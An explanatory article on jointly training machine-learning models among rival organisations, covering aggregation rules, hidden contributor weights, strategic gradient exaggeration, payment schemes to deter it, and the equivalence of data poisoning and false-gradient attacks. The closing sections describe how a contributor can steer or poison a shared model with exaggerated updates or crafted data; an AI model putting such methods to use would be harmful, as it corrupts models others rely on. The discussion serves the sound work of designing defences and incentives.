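# Whose Objectives a Jointly Trained Model Serves When Its Contributors Are Rivals

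## Joint training among rivals, and where their interests diverge

Organisations that compete for the same customers sometimes train one machine-learning model together, because none of them has enough data to train a good one alone. Banks do it to detect fraud, hospitals to read scans, and ten rival drug companies did it in a project called MELLODDY. The usual technique is federated learning, in which each organisation keeps its data on its own machines and sends a coordinating server only the changes that its data would make to the model. The organisations are the contributors, which many papers call "clients". They share the resulting model but may want different things from it.

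Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, tested joint training with 13 financial institutions. Swift (2025) reported that a model trained on ten million artificial transactions was twice as effective at spotting known frauds as a model trained on a single institution's data. An executive at BNY, one of the participants, credited Swift with "bringing competitive organizations together behind a greater good". Because the transactions were artificial, no bank had to put real customer data at risk, but the result is weak evidence of how well the model would detect real fraud. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

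The banks' interests are more complicated with real data. *Fighting Fraud with Federated Learning* (2025) reports that when a UK bank tightens its checks, fraudsters move to smaller banks and payment firms whose checks are weaker. So a bank's losses probably depend on both how good its defences are and how they compare with everyone else's. All the banks want less fraud, but each may also prefer that the remaining fraud happen at other firms.

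### One round of federated learning

The method and its name come from McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were working at Google and had phones in mind, but a consortium of banks follows much the same procedure. Training proceeds in rounds, and Dave and Santhanagopalan (2024), in *Google Cloud and Swift pioneer advanced AI and federated learning tech*, describe a round of the Swift project in four steps:

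1. The server sends each bank a copy of the current model. At the outset this is an anomaly detector that Swift has already trained.
2. Each bank trains its copy on its own transactions.
3. Each bank sends back an update, meaning the change in the model's parameters that this training produced, and keeps the transactions.
4. The server combines the updates into a new shared model, which goes out in the next round.

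The fourth step uses a formula called the aggregation rule. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, w = Σₖ (nₖ/n) wₖ, where wₖ is the set of parameters after contributor k's local training, nₖ is the number of examples k holds, and n is the total number of examples. A bank with six million of ten million transactions gets a weight of 0.6.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks, each on its own 600 images. When the two networks started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower loss (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce) on the full training set than either network alone. This is why the server starts every round by sending everyone the same model.

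Rivals could instead pool their raw data in one place, but privacy law or commercial secrecy often rules that out, and an update reveals no more than the data behind it, usually much less. Pooling does let whoever holds the dataset inspect the records. A federated server receives only updates, so it has no direct way to check that they came from real transactions or from honest training on them. The Swift design adds secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server compute the weighted average without access to each bank's update. This protects the banks from the server but also hides evidence that would help show which bank influenced the model.

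Even a simple comparison between the two approaches is hard to obtain. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on joint training between organisations. One of them, from a company that supplies the software, complained that organisations want to see results as good as those from centralised training even when they cannot train centrally.

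### Three sources of conflict

Whether rivalry matters depends on whether and how contributors use the model. Wu and Yu (2021) distinguish three cases in *MarS-FL*. In the first, contributors don't use the model themselves and usually join for money. In the second, they use it but don't care how well it works for others, like patients who each want a prediction about their own health. In the third, they use it to compete. Wu and Yu give the example of digital banks that train a model of creditworthiness together, where a large bank with good data may stay out for fear of helping smaller ones take its customers.

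The interests of contributors who use the model can diverge for three reasons. We can write each as a reward function, a formula for what the contributor is trying to maximise. Let θ be the finished model and Fᵢ(θ) its average loss on data like contributor i's.

The mildest conflict comes from heterogeneity, which means that the contributors' data differ. The reward is minus one's own loss:

Rᵢ = −Fᵢ(θ)

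Suppose one bank sees mostly stolen cards and another mostly forged invoices. Even if neither wants to harm the other, a shared model of limited capacity that gets better at detecting forged invoices may get worse at detecting stolen cards. In *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chakarov, Tsoy and colleagues (2024) showed that such differences in data are enough for a contributor that cares only about its own accuracy to gain by exaggerating its updates. This is a form of steering, which means changing one's input so that the shared model serves one better. Contributors may also do less work. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) considers contributors that weigh the cost of labelling data against the joint model's benefit for their own data.

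Contributors can also disagree about what the model should do. Here the reward is the model's score under the contributor's own preferences:

Rᵢ = the average of rmᵢ(x) over the answers x that the model produces

The function rmᵢ is a reward model, which scores each answer by how much contributor i likes it. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula for groups that share one language model, such as hospitals in the same city with different specialities. The banks that share the fraud model also have different preferences. One would rather block a few honest payments than miss a fraud, and another would rather not annoy its customers. A bigger model could resolve a conflict over data by learning both stolen cards and forged invoices, but it wouldn't resolve this conflict, because it can't both block and allow the same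 doubtful payment unless each bank gets its own version.

Rivalry proper is when a contributor gains because other contributors' models are worse. Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, write the reward as rivals' average loss minus a multiple of one's own:

Rᵢ = (average of F(θⱼ) over the rivals j) − λF(θᵢ)

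The number λ says how much the contributor cares about its own model relative to damaging the others. F has no subscript because all of them are trying to learn the same thing, but θ now has one, and that matters. If everybody used the identical model for the identical task, nobody could hurt a rival without suffering the same loss. Sabotage, which means changing one's input so that rivals end up with worse models, pays when the saboteur can keep a cleaner copy for itself. (It can also pay when the data differ, since the same damage then falls unevenly.)

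The reward formula assumes a link between a rival's model and a firm's own income but doesn't explain it. *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors* (Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau, 2026) models this link for firms that exchange raw data, which shows that rivalry is not specific to federated learning. A firm's profit in the model is its market share times the precision of its predictions. In the simplest version, its market share is its precision divided by the sum of all firms' precisions. If two firms have precisions of 0.8 and 0.6, the more precise firm has 57% of the market and a profit of about 0.457. If they share data until both reach 0.9, that firm's market share falls to 50% and its profit falls to 0.45, even though its model has improved.

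That argument applies only to sharing everything equally. Colin-Mourre and colleagues proved that, in their setting, there is always a way to share data that leaves every firm better off than not sharing. One way is to hand out data in amounts that keep the firms' relative market shares fixed. The proof assumes that the firms' data differ only in quantity, which is unlikely to hold if, for example, one bank specialises in invoices.

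Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026) argue in *Cooperate to Compete* that schemes that reward contributors for how much they improve the joint model ignore what a contributor loses when the improvement goes to its competitors. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had already noted that contributors may fear helping competitors who put in less and receive the same final model.

How much of this happens in practice is harder to say. Everyone Kuo and colleagues interviewed described projects based on legal contracts between organisations with an established relationship, and every deployment had one trusted coordinator. Partnerships tended to form between organisations of similar size, where it is easier to agree on a fair outcome. This could mean that rivals behave well once they have signed a contract, but it could equally mean that the partnerships with the sharpest conflicts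 never started. Interviews with people who work on such projects can't easily show which explanation is right.

### The rational rival and the worst-case attacker

Computer scientists worried about bad updates long before they worried about competitors. From the study of unreliable computer networks, they borrowed the idea of a "Byzantine" participant, which may send anything at all. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights, including plain averaging, can tolerate even one such participant. *ProDiGy* (2025), a more recent defence, still assumes attackers who know the aggregation rule and everyone's updates, work together, and want only to disrupt the training. It also assumes that they are fewer than half of the participants.

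Protecting against such an opponent requires more training steps. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied training on m machines of which a fraction α is Byzantine. The number of steps needed to reach an error of ε grows roughly as 1/(ε²m) + α²/ε². Adding machines shrinks the first term but not the second, and Alistarh and colleagues showed that no algorithm can do better, up to logarithmic factors. Dorner and colleagues conclude that if one must treat competitors as Byzantine, joint training may often bring no lasting advantage over training alone, however many join.

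A competing bank joined because it wants a good fraud model, and it will corrupt its updates only as far as doing so benefits it. A penalty or a better reward can therefore change its behaviour, whereas a Byzantine attacker does not respond to incentives. Rivals are harder to deal with in another respect, because defences like *ProDiGy* require an honest majority and every competitor may have the same reason to cheat. The difference between the two types is one of degree, since as λ in the reward formula falls towards zero, the rival cares only about the damage. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) examines how rules, metrics and audits change a rival's incentive to manipulate, while most earlier work proposed defences.

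### Contribution, reward and influence

Discussions of what a contributor deserves tend to conflate contribution, reward and influence. Contribution is how much a party's input improves the model on some stated measure. Reward is what the party gets in return, either money or a better copy of the model. Influence is how much the finished model's behaviour changes when the party's input or objective changes.

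A participant's influence and reward can easily be out of proportion to its contribution. Suppose a large bank's records account for most of a fraud model's accuracy, while a small card issuer's records add almost none. The issuer triples the size of its updates, which shifts which payments the model flags. The bank has contributed more, but the issuer has far more influence than its contribution suggests, and their rewards are equal if everyone receives the same finished model.

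An equal reward may also be worth more to some parties than to others. Kuo and colleagues heard that the organisations with the least or poorest data, which contribute least, often stand to gain the most from a shared model. They also heard about influence that doesn't depend on model updates. In one large consortium, an "inner circle" of more experienced members took the lead on decisions while the rest were happy to take part. If that circle picks the test the model has to do well on, it shapes the model before training starts.

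Most papers measure each party's contribution, often with the Shapley value (the party's average marginal contribution), and then allocate rewards in proportion. Few define influence. But whose goals the model serves depends on influence, and it can't be settled by measuring contributions accurately or rewarding them generously.

### Nash equilibrium and incentive compatibility

The Nash equilibrium, an idea from game theory, comes up wherever contributors act strategically. It is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no party can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Self-interested parties may settle on such a set of strategies even if all of them dislike the outcome.

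Suppose two banks each send either an honest update or one with random noise added. Each bank's reward is its rival's error minus twice its own. Noise raises the rival's error from 1 to 3 but does not affect the sender's, because the sender knows what noise it added and can subtract it. If both are honest, each scores 1 − 2 = −1. If only one adds noise, it scores 3 − 2 = 1 and its honest rival scores 1 − 6 = −5. If both add noise, each scores 3 − 6 = −3. Each bank does better by adding noise whatever the other does, so both add it and end up worse off than if both had been honest. In their full game, with many contributors, Dorner and colleagues found a similar incentive for heavy manipulation.

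A scheme is incentive compatible if honesty is each party's best choice, given stated assumptions. In the example, a fine of 3 for adding noise would achieve this if the server could detect the noise. Chakarov and colleagues use a weak form, in which an honest contributor does almost as well as it could, provided that all the others are honest too. Sun and colleagues use the strong form, called strategyproofness, which requires honesty to be best whatever the others report. Under the weak form, honesty is an equilibrium, or nearly one, but there may also be dishonest equilibria, and Dorner and colleagues cite an experiment in which human raters ended up in one.

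Schemes also differ in which lies they deter. The data-sharing contract of Colin-Mourre and colleagues is strategyproof only against firms that understate how much data they have, a narrower guarantee than the term suggests. Even a scheme that deterred every lie would only ensure that the aggregation rule receives honest inputs. It would not settle whether the bank with six million of the ten million transactions should have six-tenths of the weight, which is decided when the rule is chosen.

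## How averaging rules weight each contributor's objective

A shared model can favour some contributors even when all of them are honest, because the aggregation rule has to settle how much each one's loss counts. Federated averaging, the weighted average that McMahan and colleagues introduced, aims to minimise

F(θ) = Σᵢ pᵢFᵢ(θ), with pᵢ = nᵢ/n

As before, Fᵢ is the average loss on contributor i's data and nᵢ/n is i's share of the records. Multiplying Fᵢ by nᵢ/n gives every record the same weight, as if the contributors had pooled their data. One advantage is that moving records between firms doesn't change the objective, so a firm can't gain weight by splitting into subsidiaries. But counting records rather than firms, customers or money lost to fraud is still a choice, even though it looks neutral. *FedShuffle* (Horvath, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) uses size weights and notes that other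 weights would change the solution. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from a plain average of the contributors' losses, under which a firm with a thousand records counts as much as one with a million.

An experiment with four simulated hospitals shows how much the unit used for weighting can matter. In *Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets*, Baykara, Pandey and colleagues (2025) cut public recordings of brain activity into overlapping two-second segments. The largest site by segments, CHB-MIT, had about 77% of them, and Helsinki had under 6%. But Helsinki had 79 of the 129 patients, while CHB-MIT had 22. Averaging weighted by segments produced a model that was 89.0% accurate at CHB-MIT and 50.8% accurate at Helsinki, about as good as guessing. When every site trained on a random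 subset of the same size and had equal weight, Helsinki's accuracy rose to 81.7%.

The technical case for size weights is that more data usually produces a more reliable local model. *FedVG* (2026) accepts this when contributors have similar data, but notes that a local model's quality may not track size when their data differ. On one image dataset, *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) found that equal weights raised overall accuracy by 1.37 percentage points compared with size weights. That is a small gain on one dataset, and it has no bearing on which weights are fairer, but it means that size weights can't be assumed to be more accurate.

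### Why more training steps bring more weight

Contributors that agree on a set of weights may still not get them. In each round, contributor i takes τᵢ training steps, each on a small batch of its records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved that when the number of steps differs between contributors, federated averaging optimises a different objective from the stated one. Contributor i's actual weight is

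wᵢ = pᵢτᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ

This mismatch is called objective inconsistency. We can derive it for a model with a single parameter θ, where contributor i prefers the value eᵢ and has loss ½(θ − eᵢ)².

1. The gradient of the loss is θ − eᵢ. A step with learning rate η therefore moves the model a fraction η of the way towards eᵢ.
2. After τᵢ steps, the remaining distance is (1 − η)^τᵢ times what it was. The contributor's update is Kᵢ(eᵢ − θ), where Kᵢ = 1 − (1 − η)^τᵢ.
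3. The server adds the weighted average of the updates, Σᵢ pᵢKᵢ(eᵢ − θ), to θ.
4. The model stops moving when that sum is zero, which happens at θ = Σᵢ pᵢKᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ pᵢKᵢ.
5. If η is small, Kᵢ is approximately ητᵢ. The η cancels, which leaves the weights pᵢτᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ.

Suppose a large firm has 9,000 records and a small firm has 3,000, so their stated weights are 75% and 25%. The large firm prefers the value 0 and the small firm prefers 1, so the stated objective is lowest at 0.25. In each round, both firms make one pass over their data in batches of 30, which takes the large firm 300 steps and the small firm 100. Multiplying each firm's stated weight by its number of steps (pᵢτᵢ) gives 0.75 × 300 = 225 and 0.25 × 100 = 25. The actual weights are therefore 90% and 10%, and the model ends up at 0.10.

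When each contributor makes the same number of passes over its data, dataset size counts twice, once in the average and once in the number of training steps. Horvath and colleagues showed that this makes the weights proportional to the square of each dataset's size. They also noted that most practical implementations use equal passes, as did the original description of federated averaging. If the formula carried over to the hospital experiment, CHB-MIT's actual weight was closer to 97% than 77%, and Helsinki's was about 0.5%. Training on equal subsets removed both the size weights and the extra steps, so comparing the two runs doesn't show how much of the damage each caused.

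The 90% in the example is the limit for small learning rates. At η = 0.01, the formula in step 4 gives 0.18 instead of 0.10, because the large firm gets so close to its preferred value within a round that its later steps add little.

Neural networks don't have quadratic losses, but Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for smooth losses in general, again with a small learning rate. The gradient of the stated objective need not shrink to zero, however long training lasts. Their bound on what remains is proportional to χ²κ², where χ² = Σᵢ (pᵢ − wᵢ)²/wᵢ measures the gap between stated and actual weights and κ² measures how much the contributors' gradients differ. In the example, χ² is 0.25. The problem could therefore be negligible for banks with nearly identical data, but not for contributors that want different things from the model.

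They also simulated 30 contributors with quadratic losses. When the number of steps per round ranged from 1 to 96, with a mean of 30, ordinary averaging converged to a point away from the stated optimum. The gap remained when every contributor drew a new random number of steps each round, even though no contributor then had a lasting advantage. FedProx, an existing method that pulls each contributor's copy back towards the shared model during training, narrowed the gap slightly but converged more slowly.

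### Dividing each update by its number of steps

The fix that Wang and colleagues proposed, FedNova, divides each update Δᵢ by the number of steps behind it before averaging:

new θ = θ + (Σⱼ pⱼτⱼ) × Σᵢ pᵢΔᵢ/τᵢ

In the example, the server divides the large firm's update by 300 and the small firm's by 100, averages the results with weights of 75% and 25%, and multiplies by 250 to keep the model moving at a reasonable speed. With a small learning rate, the model now settles at 0.25. In the 30-contributor simulation, FedNova came much closer to the stated optimum than ordinary averaging did whenever contributors took different numbers of steps.

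Wang and colleagues also tested FedNova on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, split unevenly among 16 contributors. Because of the uneven split, two passes over a contributor's data took anywhere from 16 to 408 steps. FedNova raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.3%. The method is still in use. *Local Epochs as Optimal Stopping* (Xiao, Wang and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lets contributors stop training at different times and relies on this kind of division to keep those that train longer from gaining weight.

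Dividing by the number of steps works properly only if later steps move the model about as far as earlier ones. At η = 0.01 they don't, so the model in the example settles at 0.40, which overcorrects in favour of the small firm. Horvath and colleagues change the learning rate instead, so that a firm with three times as much data takes steps a third as long. If the small firm keeps the rate of 0.01 and the large firm uses 0.0033, the model settles at 0.25, as intended.

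The FedShuffle method also changes how the server combines updates when only some contributors take part. On a Shakespeare text task, it reached 59.6% accuracy, compared with 48.6% for ordinary averaging and 43.3% for FedNova. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, the three methods were within one percentage point of each other. Correcting the weights therefore does not reliably make the model more accurate, and FedNova can do worse than ordinary averaging, the rule it corrects.

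Both methods restore the stated weights. If the two firms had agreed on equal weights, the target would have been 0.5, and the same corrections would have reached it. Whether the large firm deserves 75% is a question about whose loss should count, which also arises under other objectives, such as minimising the loss of the worst-off contributor.

In *Asking the Crowd the Right Question*, Kuruzov, Vishovan and colleagues (2026) try to work out which weights are best. They treat contributors as noisy observers of a single truth, whose individual distortions cancel out across the group, and show that no optimiser can make up for a bad set of weights. This approach may suit hospitals whose scanners need calibrating, but it doesn't help when one firm prefers 0 and another prefers 1, because neither firm is wrong.

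The stated weights also depend on honest reporting. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) points out that contributors report their own dataset sizes in federated averaging, and proposes estimating weights by probing their models. A dishonest firm could gain influence by overstating its dataset size or scaling up its updates.

### Learning rates, sampling and dropout

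A firm's training settings can also raise or lower its weight, even if the firm is honest. In the general formula of Wang and colleagues, wᵢ is proportional to pᵢ times the sum of the factors contributor i's software applies to its gradients. Doubling the firm's learning rate doubles that sum.

Suppose two firms have the same amount of data and both take 100 steps. If one of them cuts its learning rate by 1% after every step, its factors add up to about 63 instead of 100, and its weight falls from 50% to 39%. Momentum, a common technique in which each step carries over part of the previous ones, can have the opposite effect. If the firm keeps its learning rate constant and uses momentum of 0.9, its factors add up to 910 and its weight rises to 90%. An engineer might turn momentum on just to train faster. FedNova can also correct for these changes by dividing each firm's update by the sum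 of its factors rather than by its number of steps.

Sampling adds another hidden weight. When a project has many contributors, the server often picks a few each round and rescales their weights to add up to one. Horvath and colleagues give the example of three contributors with one, two and three records, of which the server picks two at random. The stated weights are 16.7%, 33.3% and 50%, but the average weights are 19.4%, 35.6% and 45%. This time the smallest contributor gains, because it never shares a round with both of the others. Dividing each stated weight by the contributor's probability of selection, without rescaling afterwards, corrects this.

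A consortium of a few organisations can include everyone in every round, but connections fail and servers go down. Xiang and colleagues illustrate the effect of uneven participation with two contributors who have equal stated weights and prefer the values 0 and 100. If the first is available in 90% of rounds and the second in 30%, and the server averages whatever arrives, the model settles at about 18 on average instead of 50. *Exact and Linear Convergence for Federated Learning under Arbitrary Client Participation* (2025) notes that federated averaging may miss the intended optimum under uneven participation even if the learning rate decreases over time.

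Weng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Heterogeneity-Aware Client Sampling* that if the server treats a lost update as no change, a contributor's weight is proportional to its success rate times its number of steps. If the small firm in the earlier example loses a fifth of its updates, dividing by steps leaves the weights at 79% and 21% rather than 75% and 25%. They correct both problems together by adjusting how often the server selects each contributor.

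The timing of a contributor's absences can matter as much as their number. In *Analyzing the Impact of Participant Failures in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Stricker, Bermbach and Zirpins (2025) trained image classifiers with 4 to 10 simulated organisations over 20 rounds, and let the one with the most data take part in only two of them. When those were the first two rounds or two in the middle, the model improved but lost the gain within a few rounds. Taking part in the last two helped most. With very uneven data, the remaining organisations also overestimated the model's quality, because the test no longer included the missing organisation's data. A bank that dropped out early could therefore receive a model that works badly for its customers despite good test results.

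Some systems don't wait for slow contributors and apply each update as it arrives. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (Chang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that faster contributors then send more updates and pull the model towards their own data. The paper proposes that the server keep the latest gradient from every contributor and average all of them whenever a new one arrives. This equalises the weights, but it uses some gradients that contributors computed on an older version of the model.

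All these corrections deal with organisations that have already joined. In *Who Trains Matters*, Morishita (2026) distinguishes joining a project from taking part in a given round, and proves that correcting only for participation can leave a lasting error if those who joined aren't representative of those the model is meant to serve. In simulations, giving more weight to the kinds of contributor that rarely joined removed most of the error. But this requires every relevant kind of contributor to have some chance of joining. If every large bank stays out, as the one in Wu and Yu's example does, the server has no large-bank updates to reweight.

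## How a contributor can pull the shared model toward its own data

Extra training steps can accidentally give a firm more influence over the shared model, but a firm whose data differ from everyone else's also has reason to seek that influence deliberately by exaggerating its updates.

### Four contributors and one exaggerated gradient

Chakarov and colleagues illustrate this with four contributors who share a model with a single parameter x. Their losses are

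F₁ = x², F₂ = (x − 1)² + 1, F₃ = 3(x − 2)² + 2, F₄ = (x − 0.5)² + 3

In every round, each contributor sends the gradient of its loss, and the server takes one step based on the plain average of the four gradients. The average loss is 1.5x² − 3.75x + 4.8125, which is lowest at x = 1.25. The first contributor's own loss is lowest at 0. If it sends 6x instead of its true gradient, 2x, the server in effect minimises 2x² − 3.75x + 4.8125, and the model settles at 0.9375.

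| Contributor | Preferred value | Loss if all are honest | Loss if the first triples its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1.56 | 0.88 |
| Second | 1 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Third | 2 | 3.69 | 5.39 |
| Fourth | 0.5 | 3.56 | 3.19 |
| Average | | 2.47 | 2.62 |

The second and fourth contributors gain too, because they also prefer values below 1.25. Three of the four therefore have reason to welcome the manipulation, but it harms the third more than it helps the others combined.

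A contributor with a steeper loss has more weight in the average. The third contributor starts with half of the total weight and the first with a sixth, because the third's loss is three times as steep as the first's. If the first triples its gradient, each of them has 37.5%. If the first multiplies its gradient by a, the model settles at 7.5/(5 + a), so by increasing a, the first can bring the model as close as it likes to its own optimum at 0.

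Steering is tempting because the average loss is nearly flat around its minimum. Moving the model from 1.25 to 1.15 raises the average loss by only 0.015 but cuts the first contributor's loss by 0.24. *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (Chen and Wang, 2026) derives the effect for N contributors with equally steep squared losses. After long training, a contributor that multiplies its gradients by *a* reduces its own error to (N/(*a* + N − 1))² of what it would otherwise be. Doubling its gradients cuts its error by 31% among five contributors but by only 9% among twenty, so a model is easier to steer when fewer contributors train it.

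A contributor gains less from exaggerating its data when that data is noisy. In another example from Chakarov and colleagues, each contributor sends one noisy measurement and wants the average to be close to its own true mean. Suppose there are four contributors, the first has a mean of 2, and the overall mean is 1. If the noise has a variance of 1, the first does best by multiplying its measurement by 2.4, which roughly halves its expected squared error, from 1.25 to 0.64. Once the variance reaches 8, exaggerating no longer helps, because it also magnifies the noise. Contributors with a lot of unusual data therefore have the most to gain from steering the model.

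Other contributors can exaggerate too. If the third contributor also triples its gradient, the model settles at 1.39, and the first has a loss of 1.94, higher than if everyone had been honest. Each of them can then lower its loss by exaggerating more, so without a penalty the example has no equilibrium.

The measurement game has an equilibrium, which Chakarov and colleagues solved for contributors who each choose in advance a factor by which to scale their measurements. If there are very many contributors, and their means vary around a common centre as much as that centre varies around zero, everyone doubles their measurements in equilibrium, and everyone's expected squared error is twice what it would be under honesty. If all the contributors have the same mean, the conflict disappears, and the equilibrium factors give the most accurate estimate.

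### Charging for large updates

To discourage exaggeration, Chakarov and colleagues have the server charge contributor i in each round

pᵢ = C(‖mᵢ‖² − the mean of ‖mⱼ‖² over the other contributors)

where mᵢ is the update that i sends, ‖mᵢ‖² is its squared length and C is a price. A contributor with a longer update than the others pays, and one with a shorter update receives money. The budget balances because each squared length appears once with a plus sign, in the sender's own bill, and N − 1 times with a minus sign, divided by N − 1, in everyone else's. The server therefore makes no profit from the scheme and has no reason to encourage long updates.

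The second term doesn't depend on what contributor i does, so the deterrent comes entirely from the first. The argument for why it works has three steps:

1. Let d be the typical distance between the update a contributor sends and its true one. The benefit of exaggerating is at most kd, where k depends on the learning rate, the number of contributors and how much the contributor's reward changes with the model.
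2. The extra charge is at least Cd².
3. Exaggerating can therefore pay only if d is less than k/C. To keep d below a small tolerance ε, the server sets C = k/ε.

This gives the weak, approximate form of incentive compatibility and keeps a contributor's best strategy close to honesty when the others are honest. Halving the tolerance doubles the price. The server also has to know how much money a better model is worth to each contributor, which rivals may not want to reveal.

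The prices in the theorem can be impractically high. The proof calculates k from a limit on how much a change in an early update can affect the final model. With a small learning rate, that limit grows by a factor of about √2 for each remaining round. With 100 rounds to go, it has grown by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and the price grows with it. The theorem assumes strongly convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so the effect of an early change should actually fade during training. Much lower prices would probably work, but the theorem doesn't show how low they could be.

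### What an honest outlier pays

The rule does tax an honest contributor whose data are unusual. In the four-contributor example, the true gradients at x = 1.25 are 2.5, 0.5, −4.5 and 1.5, so their squares are 6.25, 0.25, 20.25 and 2.25. The table shows what each contributor pays per round once the model has settled; negative numbers are money received.

| Contributor | All honest | First triples its gradient |
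|---|---|---|
| First | −1.3C | 17.8C |
| Second | −9.3C | −24.3C |
| Third | 17.3C | 29.8C |
| Fourth | −6.7C | −23.3C |

The third contributor reports honestly and pays 17.3C per round. If the first contributor cheats, the third's payment rises to 29.8C, while the first pays only 17.8C, so the size of a payment is weak evidence of who is cheating. The rule still deters the first contributor, which would receive 1.3C if it reported honestly.

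To estimate what this deterrence costs the third contributor, suppose that money and loss are in the same units and that the model spends nearly all of training at its settled point. Tripling lowers the first contributor's loss by 0.68 and costs it 19.2C per round. A price just high enough to cancel that benefit makes the honest third contributor pay about 0.62 over the whole run. Removing the incentive for small exaggerations as well takes about twice the price, so the third would pay about 1.24. The price would have to be higher still to deter a contributor that exaggerates only in the last few rounds, because it would pay for exaggerating in only those rounds. The third might accept even 1.24, because the first's tripling would raise its loss by 1.70, but it gains nothing from paying if the first would have been honest anyway.

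One could defend the charge as a price for influence, since the third contributor has half of the weight, but a large gradient at the settled point is also a sign that the model suits a contributor badly. If all the losses were equally steep, the charge would rise with the squared distance between the shared model and the contributor's preferred value, so the contributors the model serves worst would pay those it serves best.

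Chakarov and colleagues proved a limit on these payments that grows with heterogeneity. An honest contributor's expected payment per round is at most C(2ζ² + ρ²), plus terms that vanish with the tolerance. Here ζ² limits the difference between the squared gradient lengths of any contributor's loss and the average loss, and ρ² limits how much the noise in contributors' gradients can differ. The limit includes ρ² because noise lengthens updates, so a hospital with noisier data pays more than one whose data are the same on average but less noisy.

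For fixed heterogeneity, the limit on total payments falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of contributors, N, grows, because each has less power over the model and a lower price is enough. A consortium of four gets little of this benefit. The theorem also compares honesty with exaggeration only among contributors that have already joined, so it doesn't guarantee that an outlier would want to join.

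### Experiments and a version without a server

Chakarov and colleagues tested the rule on three tasks: recognising handwritten characters (FeMNIST), predicting the next character in Shakespeare, and judging the sentiment of tweets. For each task they grouped the data of hundreds or thousands of users into three contributors. One contributor multiplied its gradients by a fixed factor of up to three, while the other two were honest. They used a constant price instead of the price in the theorem.

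Without payments, a contributor that exaggerated benefited on FeMNIST and Shakespeare, and marginally on Twitter. When the price was high enough, it did worse the more it exaggerated. The same was true under ordinary federated averaging.

These results suggest that the rule works for neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. They are weaker evidence about fairness, because the plots show the deviating contributor's reward but not what the other two paid. Each contributor also held a third of several thousand people's handwriting, and those thirds are probably more alike than the customers of two different banks, so the experiments may understate both the temptation to deviate and the tax.

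Chen and Wang developed a version for contributors that exchange model parameters directly with their neighbours, without a server. In each round, neighbours compare how abruptly their parameters have changed course, and the one with the larger change pays the other. Both can calculate the amount from parameters they have already exchanged, so neither has to trust the other's report. The total a contributor can gain by cheating stays finite however long training lasts, whereas Chen and Wang point out that the limit on this gain grows without bound in the scheme of Chakarov and colleagues.

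Their scheme also partly fixes the tax on outliers, because an honest contributor's expected payments shrink to zero over time. An outlier still has a long gradient at the optimum, but its parameters stop moving as the learning rate falls. It may still pay a lot in early rounds, and Chen and Wang acknowledge that stronger guarantees of honesty require higher payments, which could deter some participants from joining. In tests on FeMNIST and Shakespeare with five contributors, two of which manipulated their gradients, a high enough price made honesty the best choice.

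Both schemes cover a limited set of lies. They assume that a contributor may lengthen its update or add random noise. Chakarov and colleagues also allow for some changes of direction, provided that the update has at least as large a component along the true gradient as an honest one would. Their rule doesn't charge for an update of normal length that points in a different direction.

### Correct computations on chosen data

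In the four-contributor example, the false gradient 6x is what an honest contributor with the loss 3x² would send, so the server can't tell from the update alone whether the contributor is honest. The server could ask each contributor to prove that it computed its gradient correctly from its data, using methods researchers have already developed. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* notes that this work is usually kept separate from the design of incentives.

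A contributor can shift the shared model by choosing its training data as well as by sending false gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, compared the two methods in personalised federated learning, where each contributor has its own model and a penalty keeps it close to a shared one. They assumed that the losses are convex, the learning rate is constant, and a contributor with enough honest data ends up with the personal model it wants. Under these assumptions, they proved that a contributor can bring the shared model to a given target by sending false gradients that converge over time if and only if it can bring the model as close as it likes to that target by training honestly on a crafted dataset.

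As Farhadkhani and colleagues point out, a contributor with a crafted dataset can hand over all of its data and prove that it did every calculation as instructed. To establish honesty, an auditor would therefore have to compare the data with something outside the training system, such as a bank's payment records. Where there is no correct answer to compare with, as in content moderation, a contributor can always claim that its data reflect its real views.

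The assumptions behind the equivalence generally fail for deep neural networks, because many different sets of parameters compute the same function, but the theory can still apply when contributors train only the last layer. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) showed in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* that, in a worst case, poisoned data can match the damage of false gradients in neural networks too.

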